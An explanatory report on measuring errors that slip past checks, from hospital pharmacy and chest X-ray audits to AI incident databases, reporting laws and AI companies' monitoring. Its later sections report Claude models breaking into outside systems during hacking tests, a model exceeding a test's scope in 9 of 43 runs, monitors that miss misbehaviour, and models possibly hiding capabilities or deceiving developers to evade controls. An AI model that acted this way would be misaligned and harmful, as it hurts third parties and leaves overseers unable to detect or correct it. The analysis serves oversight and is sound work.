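Suppose that hospital staff reported 60 errors in a month, that a separate review of patients' records found 50, and that 10 errors are on both lists. The two lists together contain 100 different errors. Staff had reported 10 of the 50 errors that the review found, so they appear to report about 20% of errors, and if 60 is 20% of the total, there were 300. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. A formula that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951 corrects for that:

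estimated errors = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 282

About 182 errors are therefore on neither list. This estimate is imprecise because only 10 errors are on both lists, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 150 to 410.

The method can require little new data collection, because many organisations already have both lists, as the FAA did with its official records and its controllers' confidential reports. It is harder to decide whether two entries describe the same error. If the hospital fails to match 3 of the 10 shared errors, the overlap falls to 7 and the estimate rises to 388.

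A more serious problem is the formula's assumption that being on one list doesn't make an error more likely to be on the other. The assumption fails if the record reviewers read the staff's incident reports first. If that raised the overlap from 10 errors to 25 and the lists stayed the same length, the estimated total would drop to about 119. The hospital would conclude that only about 34 errors were on neither list, instead of 182.

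The assumption also fails if some errors are easier for everyone to notice. A wrong drug that caused a rash is likely to be on both lists, while a missed dose that nobody wrote down will be on neither. If the hospital had another 200 errors that neither staff nor reviewers could have detected, the lists would still contain 60 and 50 errors, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 282 when the true total was nearly 500. But if the two groups look for different things, such as staff mostly reporting falls and reviewers mostly finding infections, the lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

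### When the checker and the auditor share blind spots

An AI auditor could re-examine all 100,000 approved orders for less than a pharmacist would charge to examine 2,000. But if it uses a model similar to the checker's, it will probably miss many of the same errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 errors and the AI checker catches 600. The AI auditor, examining the same orders, catches 700, including 590 that the checker also caught. Together they find 710, and Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 712. The hospital would think that about 2 errors remained undetected, when the real number was 290.

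A random sample does not solve the problem if the same AI auditor examines it. The auditor catches 70% of all errors, but only 110 of the 400 that escaped the checker, or 27.5%. In a sample of 2,000 approved orders containing 8 errors, it would find about 2. The hospital would then estimate 100 escaped errors, or about 140 after correcting for the 70% catch rate, instead of 400. To correct the estimate properly, the hospital needs the auditor's catch rate on errors that the checker misses, which an ordinary accuracy test does not measure.

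People who work independently can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then tested them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Two AI models that learned from much of the same text could well share more mistakes than those programmers did, and two copies of one model almost certainly would. The overlap will vary with the task, so a hospital has to measure it.

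A hospital can estimate how many errors its AI auditor misses by having pharmacists re-examine part of the auditor's sample. If the pharmacists find 8 errors where the auditor found 2, the hospital knows roughly how far to trust the auditor's other results. Pharmacists have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the automated checker's. A different kind of evidence, such as a blood test that shows too much of a drug, is even better.

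### Chest X-rays that only software would read

Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that chest X-rays are normal, and several companies sell software that could do this for them. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes two English hospital trusts that use such software, but only to support the people making the diagnosis. UK regulations currently require a human to sign off every report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). If the rules change, hospitals will need to know how many serious findings the software misses.

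To estimate unreported errors, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial, in which software analyses real cases without affecting care. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* reports that over 12 months the software processed 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five British hospital sites and classified 12,422 of them as normal. The published percentages imply that radiologists agreed on about 11,670 of those and reported the other 750 or so as abnormal.

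Experts reviewed the cases in which the software and the report disagreed, excluding 412 in which a language-processing program had misread the report. They identified 31 clinically significant findings that the software had missed. If all 412 exclusions came from the 750 disagreements, about 340 real disagreements remained, and the experts judged fewer than one in ten of them clinically significant. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a miss. Nash and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, so a hospital should choose one before starting an audit.

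Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still read the X-rays that the software called abnormal, so the risk of letting it report alone comes entirely from the 12,422 that it called normal. Among those, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

Even that is a minimum, because the review of disagreements could not reveal findings that both the software and the radiologist had missed. The number of those findings depends on what share of the software's misses the radiologists caught. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), a Danish study, found that radiologists' reports identified 93.5% of X-rays with critical findings. If the British radiologists caught the same share of the software's significant misses, there were about 33 in total. If they caught half, there were 62. Half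 is plausible, since most of the misses that Storey and colleagues identified were subtle or overlapping lesions, which are probably hard for radiologists as well.

Having experts re-read a random sample of the X-rays that both had called normal would have narrowed this down. If they had re-read 1,200 and found no shared misses, the rule of three would put the total among all 11,670 at no more than about 29.

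Software and radiologists do sometimes miss the same cancer. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* describes a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospitals, in which 558 patients had lung cancer. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was about 45 days, but it was 177 days when both the software and the radiologist had initially missed the cancer. The trial's 28,000 expert reviews were again of disagreements, so these cancers were found in some other way. A hospital that let software report alone could look for misses by checking the earlier X-rays of everyone it later diagnosed with lung cancer. It would have to wait about six months for a typical case, and it would learn little about conditions that are less likely to bring the patient back.

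### What British radiologists recommend

In March 2026, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists published *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, which recommends regularly auditing AI already in use against a reference standard. Ideally, that standard is laboratory results or the patient's eventual outcome, but a radiologist's report is acceptable. The guidance also recommends tracking how often the AI and radiologists disagree.

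Its worked example is software that detects a collapsed lung. In the simpler version of the audit, staff re-examine the X-rays that the software flagged. In the more thorough version, they compare the software's results with all the radiologists' reports and re-examine the disagreements. If the software and the radiologist both found no collapsed lung, staff record the result as correct without looking at the X-ray again, so the audit, like the silent trial, cannot find collapsed lungs that both missed.

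The guidance suits software that assists a radiologist, which is the only kind British hospitals can legally use for this purpose. Its main measures would stop working if the radiologist stopped reading the X-rays. In one of its examples, a rise in disagreements between the radiologist and the software from 3% to 8% prompts an investigation, but that rate can't be measured when only the software reads the X-rays.

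Some of the guidance's other measures would still work without human checks. It suggests watching the share of images that the software flags, and describes a breast screening clinic where that share tripled, to nearly half, after an upgrade to the scanning equipment. Nobody could overlook so many extra alerts, but staff would be slower to complain if an upgrade made the software flag too few images, because they would have less work. A chart of the weekly share would show the drop. A steady share is only weak reassurance, because the software could flag more healthy patients and fewer sick ones at the same time.

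Nash and colleagues write that audits of disagreements "are no longer available" once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the AI calls normal, and suggest that radiologists still report a random selection of them. They do not expect voluntary incident reports to be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. They also suggest that seeing some normal X-rays would help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like.

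One hospital would struggle to gather enough evidence this way. In the silent trial, the software classified an average of about 2,500 X-rays per site as normal each year. If a hospital re-read 10% of those, and the software had missed a significant finding in 1 of every 400, the hospital would find no misses in more than half of years. The Royal College leaves sample sizes to local committees, which is reasonable for frequent errors. But for misses this rare, hospitals that use the same software would need to choose their samples in the same way and pool the results.

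The auditors would also be looking for something very rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* notes that radiologists who read mostly normal images may become more likely to miss abnormal ones. A hospital could counter this by adding X-rays of patients with confirmed disease to the sample, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake bombs. This would keep the auditors alert and show the hospital what share of abnormal X-rays they catch.

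### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has begun to remove a human check in stages. In October 2026 it allowed Nolla Health to use an AI system to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that doctors remain involved in the first 100 prescriptions, review the AI's prescriptions afterwards until the 500th, and then check a sample. The sample is weekly, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

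If the doctors found no errors, the rule of three would give these upper limits on the true error rate. The reports do not give the weekly sample size, so the table assumes 20 prescriptions a week. The last column assumes that doctors catch 80% of the errors in the prescriptions they review.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest likely error rate | If doctors catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% | 3.8% |
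| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% | 0.9% |
| Both stages together | 500 | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| Weekly sample, 10 weeks | 200 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Weekly sample, one year | 1,040 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

A clean first stage would therefore rule out an error rate of 1 prescription in 20, but not 1 in 50. An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500 prescriptions. The limits for combined stages also assume that the software has not changed between stages. After a major update, the count should start again from zero.

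Whether these limits are good enough depends on the harm an error could do. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the software is supposed to block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A limit of 0.6% seems acceptable for a trial if most errors would cause no more than irritated skin, but it would not be acceptable for a drug that could kill someone.

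The state describes the stages differently. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only after doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, across hundreds of cases, and the software has never failed to block a patient it should have blocked. In the last stage, doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a reported injury or disagreement. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors would review at least 100, and if they found no errors in those 100, there could still be about 30 among the month's prescriptions. The page covers more than one pilot, which may explain some of the differences.

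Tying the next stage to results instead of a fixed number of prescriptions is a good idea, but a doctor's agreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was right, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In that pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

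The 97% figure is inflated because the company sought a second opinion only on disputed renewals, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first one approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86%. The first doctor's 91% approval rate is a fairer figure, although State of Utah slides indicate that the doctors agree with the AI about as often as with each other. If so, some of the remaining 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion, and a sound AI system might be unable to reach a 95% threshold in a field where doctors often disagree, though acne may be simpler.

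A reviewing doctor who relies on the same information as the AI can also miss the same errors. Doctronic's reviewers used what the AI had collected to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. TechTarget reports that in the disputed cases the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. But if a patient using the acne app does not mention that she is pregnant, a doctor who reads only the app's record will approve the same prescription as the AI. Phoning a random sample of patients would reveal such errors.

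Utah requires some outside checks. Auditing firms and academic organisations review the AI's decisions and test its safeguards, which amounts to seeding errors. However, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), outside auditors receive individual records only with the patients' identities removed. This protects privacy but probably prevents them from finding out whether a patient later needed treatment for a reaction.

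### Measuring the human check before removing it

A hospital can't judge from an estimate of 400 escapes a year whether automation made its patients less safe, because the pharmacists also let errors through. In Australia, Li and colleagues found that staff had detected only about 26% of potentially serious prescribing errors. Plesner and colleagues found that radiologists' reports identified 72.3% of abnormal chest X-rays, while the AI identified 99.1%, but did so by flagging most of the normal ones too. A hospital that audits only the new check may reject software that is better than the people it replaced, or keep software that is worse.

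It should therefore measure the human check while it still exists. One way is to audit orders that pharmacists approved and later audit orders that the software approved, but this needs very large samples. Suppose auditors find 12 errors in 2,000 orders before the change and 8 in 2,000 afterwards. The estimates are 600 and 400 escapes per 100,000 orders, but the difference could easily be due to chance. To detect a real difference of this size reliably, the auditors would have to examine about 20,000 orders in each period.

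Running both checks on the same orders for a few months takes much less work. The pharmacists continue as usual, the software records what it would have done, and neither sees the other's decision. Experts then examine every order that either of them stopped. For example, 30,000 orders might produce this result:

| | Software stopped it | Software passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist stopped it | 165 errors | 75 errors |
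| Pharmacist passed it | 45 errors | Unknown |

Working alone, the software would have missed the 75 errors that only the pharmacists caught, but it would have stopped 45 that they missed. Replacing the pharmacists with the software would therefore have let through 30 more errors, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The hospital doesn't need to know how many errors both missed, because those would have escaped either way. Shared blind spots therefore don't affect this comparison, though they undermine most of the estimates above.

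The experts should also grade the errors by how much harm they could do. If most of the 75 were duplicate orders for mild painkillers and most of the 45 were overdoses, the software might be the safer check despite missing more. They should examine a random sample of the orders that both checks passed, because the comparison shows which check is better but not whether either is good enough.

Radiology departments already have most of what they need for this. The silent trial of chest X-rays counted significant findings that the radiologists caught and the software missed. The Royal College recommends counting the reverse, findings that the software caught and the radiologists missed, before a tool goes live. A hospital that made both counts on the same X-rays, with the same definition of a significant finding, could fill in the table.

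During the parallel run, the hospital should also record how many of the errors that pharmacists catch are reported as near misses. This number shows how many near misses will disappear from the count when the pharmacists leave. The parallel run cannot show how doctors and nurses will behave without pharmacists, so the hospital still needs a random audit after the change.

A hospital that has already removed its pharmacists' review can recover part of the baseline by having pharmacists check a random tenth of new orders for a few months, without telling them what the software decided. The pharmacists may be out of practice and catch fewer errors than they once did, which would make the software look better by comparison. If they still catch many serious errors that the software misses, the hospital has good reason to bring the review back.

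## Judging AI systems after release

A hospital that automated its pharmacists' review can bring some pharmacists back for a few months to see what errors they catch. A company that runs a chatbot or an AI agent usually cannot do this, because millions of people use the product in private and no professional ever checked its output. Outsiders learn about these systems' errors from journalists, from reports that companies file with regulators, and from companies' searches of their own records. These sources include an error only if a person or program noticed it, so interpreting a count of AI incidents first requires knowing who or what noticed them.

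### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and public submissions about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD's monitor, which listed Amazon's outages as AI incidents, also draws on the news. An error usually enters either database only if somebody sees the harm, connects it to AI and tells a journalist or a court. Mengesha and colleagues note that both contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones.

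Stories about incidents also appear late. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving driverless cars, so the most recent six months in an incident database will look safer than they were.

A raw incident count also combines changes in use, harm per use, and reporting. If use triples, harm per use halves, and journalists cover twice as large a share of cases, the count will triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) even though each use has become half as dangerous.

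To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues first write a precise question in the form "Among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many harmful events happen in this period?" They then estimate the total harm and the total exposure in two periods and compare how fast each has grown:

| | Use is growing | Use is steady | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Escalating | Concentrating |
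| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding | Receding |

The analyst grades each estimate on its evidence. The best evidence is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then expert opinion. If the experts cannot agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable.

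The option to abstain is valuable because people easily take an empty database as a sign of safety. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on cyberattacks and deepfake scams because there is no usable figure for exposure. Attackers don't announce how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Two entries, twelve entries and four million conversations

Their main example is how often a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, thoughts of suicide or self-harm when Americans turn to it about them.

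The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries described individual suicides. The 2025 entries consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader accounts covering many people. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry represented, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that came from two of the broader accounts. One was an OpenAI statement about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

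Much of the apparent growth in harm, at least 5,000-fold in a year by these totals, could come from OpenAI publishing one number. That number describes users in distress, not bad answers. The industry would have looked safer if OpenAI had not published it.

The OECD's monitor had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and the broader accounts, 1 case remained from 2024 and 3 from 2025.

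They therefore built their main estimate from other sources. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From the company's test results, they inferred that ChatGPT gave undesired responses in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these rates to all chatbots and multiplied them by estimates of the number of US users:

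| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by about two-thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half, a pattern the researchers classify as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, their model gives that classification a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

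By this estimate, the database recorded fewer than one in a million of the events in 2024. That alone is a good reason not to use its entries to measure how common those events are.

The estimate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's measurements of its own product, which is a weakness. OpenAI took the response rates from deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The decline in the rate is more reliable than the rate itself, but it assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If they had kept giving undesired responses 60% of the time, the 2025 average would be roughly 43% instead of 33%, and the total would have more than doubled, though harm per conversation would still have fallen.

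Yearly averages also don't show how the rate changed during the year. On these assumptions, the rate fell from 60% in January 2025 to 8% in December, so the average of 33% is far from the rate in either month.

### Asking experts instead

Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. They propose six phases for a type of AI incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The first phase is deliberately worded to allow for harm that has occurred without anyone finding evidence of it.

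One paper began with news-based counts and corrected them for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention. It concluded that models of this kind cannot determine risk by themselves, and that a panel of experts should declare the phase after considering the model's results with everything else they know.

The deepfake example shows why the corrections are inadequate. To estimate how much people use deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, or bookmarks, that developers gave eight major open-source projects on GitHub, and halved the value of each star after two years. Stars measure developers' interest, which may have little to do with how many fraudsters use the software. Abraham and colleagues also used Google searches for "deepfake" to correct for media attention, but if people search more because fraud is increasing, as they may, the correction would remove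 some of the real growth.

Whether a panel does better depends on what its members know. Experts on driverless cars can consult mandatory collision reports and mileage, but experts on chatbots and self-harm may have little besides the same news stories and the companies' own figures. In that case, a panel could give a weak count more authority than it deserves. Abraham and colleagues describe how easily that happens. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian attributed a similar claim to a "study".

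The estimates of Mengesha and colleagues are more useful than an expert panel for a harm that companies can measure, because a reader can change an assumption and see how the results change. An expert panel makes more sense when a regulator has to act before anyone has good numbers.

### What the law makes companies report

Compulsory reporting could avoid the dependence on journalists. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what the main laws count as a reportable incident. The European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only the developers of the most advanced models.

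| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same as California |
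| What starts the duty | The company becomes aware of the incident and a likely link to its system | The company discovers the incident | The company determines that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Must it look for incidents? | Yes, by methods it chooses | The largest developers must publish how they identify incidents | As in California |

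In all three, the duty to report starts only when the company knows about the incident. A company that stops looking could therefore report fewer incidents without breaking the reporting rule.

The EU AI Act guards against this by also requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how providers should analyse the data. A provider that only logs customers' complaints and one that audits a random sample every month might both comply, but their incident counts would not be comparable.

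According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of the largest general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

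None of these laws requires companies to report near misses in general. California's comes closest. It requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody was harmed, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But a company can report only the deceptions it detects, either because they failed or because it discovered them later. A year with no such reports could mean that no model tried to deceive the company or that the company missed every attempt.

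The reports will be of limited use to outside analysts, because neither the EU nor the states require authorities to publish them individually. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting form has separate fields for the date an incident started and the date someone detected it. If regulators published the gap between the two, readers could see whether errors were staying hidden for longer, though only for errors that someone eventually found.

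### Adverse events involving medical AI

For decades, American regulators have collected reports on medical devices, including those that contain AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration once they learn of them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

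In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined these reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A few products accounted for most of the reports.

The products with the most incident reports are not necessarily the most dangerous, because users notice some errors more easily than others. A diabetic whose glucose meter gives an absurd reading can measure again and complain to the manufacturer. A patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared may learn of the cancer a year later, and may never find out that software had read the scan. The reports also omit how many patients each device has served, so an analyst cannot tell whether a device with 50 reports has served a thousand patients or ten million.

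An incident reporting system works best when a device fails visibly, so it cannot replace random audits of the scans that software clears.

### Searching a company's own records

Unlike journalists and regulators, AI companies can search the records of what their systems did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the strength and limits of such a search.

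In some tests of its Claude models' hacking ability, Anthropic told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The company searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and in July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a set of records that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January.

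It then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test, similar to seeding errors, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble any incidents the search missed. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so it may share their blind spots.

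Auditing a random sample would not rule out many missed incidents either. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million records that the first scan did not flag and found nothing, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 470,000 incidents among the rest. For events this rare, it would be far more informative to insert known examples into the records and count how many the search finds.

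Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic for arguing that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour when it did not notice the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a longer gap, in which a fault in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. During such a gap, the count of blocked requests could fall even if users were asking for the same things.

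According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs. Some of these actions affected real people and organisations. Unlike most incident reports, this result has a known denominator, which gives a rate of 21% (95% interval 11% to 35%). That rate applies only to this test, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

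None of the four break-ins appears to meet California's definition of a reportable incident, since Anthropic does not describe any death, injury or catastrophic harm. The company chose to disclose them. Their classification was also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. The break-ins could reflect both misconfiguration and misaligned goals, much as Amazon's wiki incident involved both bad AI advice and a missing safeguard. An analyst who counts only "misalignment" would get a different total from one who counts every break-in.

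### How much activity automated reviewers examine, and how much they miss

Companies increasingly use AI models to review what their other models do. To interpret a count of the problems a reviewer finds, an outsider needs to know what share of activity the reviewer examines and what share of the problems there it catches. If it examines 90% of activity and catches 80% of the problems there, the company will find 72% of all problems.

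Companies publish little of this evidence in a form that outsiders can compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company tested its automated monitoring and the monitoring's limitations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), which summarises METR's report, gives a catch rate above 80% in artificial scenarios, but real misbehaviour may be harder to spot.

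In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities the company had missed in its monitoring of internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

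A high catch rate is more reassuring if a model would have to misbehave many times to do serious damage. Mowshowitz summarises a similar argument from Anthropic, that a model planning something harmful would have to think about it so much that the monitoring would catch it at least once. With a catch rate of 80%, the chance of missing five separate attempts is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. That calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but a reviewer that cannot recognise a certain kind of behaviour will miss it every time.

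### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well.

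They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The two conclusions are compatible. A hospital ward that uses only mild drugs may be right that its patients are safe, even if nobody there would notice a wrong dose. But it can't rely on that reasoning once it starts using stronger drugs, and AI models are quickly becoming more capable. The rating covers models up to mid-July 2026, so it provides little evidence about later ones.

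Even the argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited depends partly on detection. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. If a model could hide what it can do, tests of its ability would make it look safer than it is.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication or removed passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The company has since announced closer access for outside evaluators, which answers part of the criticism. An evaluator with that access could examine the monitoring directly, for instance by inserting known cases of misbehaviour and recording how many the company finds.

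### When users stop reading what agents do

Chatbot users normally read the answers they get, which acts as a check, however careless. But a user who gives an agent several hours of work may read only the agent's own summary, which will not mention any mistake the agent did not recognise.

Suppose that a company's agent makes an error in 2% of tasks, and that users report one in twenty of the errors they notice. Over a year, users give the agent four times as many tasks and stop following each step:

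| Per month | Users follow each step | Users read the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Tasks with an error | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors that users notice | 1,200 (60%) | 1,200 (15%) |
| Errors that users report | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that users miss | 800 | 6,800 |

The agent makes errors at the same rate per task as before, but users miss more than eight times as many of them. The company still receives 60 reports a month, although the number of tasks has quadrupled. Reports per task have therefore fallen by three-quarters, which makes the agent seem much more reliable than it was.

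Automated monitoring could make up for some of the loss, but it has relied on people to catch some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. If people had not been paying attention, some or all of the incidents they reported could have gone unrecorded. The monitors probably missed a larger share than this, because the study could not include incidents that nobody noticed.

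Some errors will still come to light without anyone monitoring the system as it works. A user will eventually notice that a deleted file is gone, and a customer who receives somebody else's invoice may complain. These outcomes meet the independence test, although they may surface weeks after the task. For less noticeable errors, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the company could pay a random sample of users to review the complete record of one task and mark anything that should not have happened.

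### A template for reporting

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form for describing a single AI incident. Someone judging whether a count of incidents is evidence of safety needs different information, most of it about how the company looked for incidents. The example below describes an invented company whose AI agent decides customers' refund requests. Staff approved each decision until April, when an AI reviewer took over.

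| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40,000 decisions | 60,000 decisions |
| Recorded errors, by who noticed | Staff 320, customers 30 | AI reviewer 180, customers 45 |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | 160 of 200: 80% (74% to 85%) | 130 of 200: 65% (58% to 71%) |
| Random audit of approved decisions | 4 errors in 2,000 | 14 errors in 2,000 |
| Estimated errors that escaped | 80 (22 to 205) | 420 (230 to 705) |
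| Independent outcome: payments that customers disputed with their bank | 24 (0.6 per 1,000) | 75 (1.25 per 1,000) |
| Changes in checking | None | 1 April: AI reviewer replaces staff. 12 May: vendor updates the reviewer |

The agent made about 10 errors per 1,000 decisions in both periods, but far more of them reached customers in the second. This rate comes from adding the errors that the check caught to the audit's estimate of those that escaped, which gives about 400 errors in the first period and 600 in the second. Recorded errors alone would suggest an improvement, since they fell from 350 to 225 while the number of decisions rose by half. Disputes with banks, which are recorded independently of both the staff and the AI reviewer, doubled as a share of decisions.

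The company can also check the rows against one another. In the first period, a catch rate of 80% and 320 caught errors imply 80 escapes, the same number the audit estimated. In the second, a catch rate of 65% and 180 caught errors imply only 97 escapes, well below the audit's range. The seeded errors were probably easier for the AI reviewer to catch than real ones, so the company should trust the audit and write harder seeded errors.

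The dates matter because a vendor's update in May could have changed the catch rate halfway through the quarter. With 14 errors, the company cannot tell whether most came before or after the update, but next quarter it could draw a separate sample for each version. It should also record changes that seem unrelated to checking, such as moving the complaint button to another page.

If a company has not measured something, it should write "not measured" instead of leaving the entry blank or writing zero. A template with three such entries is less impressive than a graph of falling incident counts, but readers can see what is missing.

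### Cost, privacy and disclosure

Companies will object that audits and seeded errors cost money they automated to save. In the example, auditing 2,000 decisions at three minutes each takes 100 hours a quarter. If staff used to spend a minute approving each decision, approving 60,000 would have taken 1,000 hours, so the audit uses up a tenth of the saving. Preparing the seeded errors takes more time. A small firm with a few hundred decisions a month cannot get a useful estimate at a reasonable price and would do better to pool its audits with other customers of the same vendor. Auditing for harmless errors may not be worthwhile.

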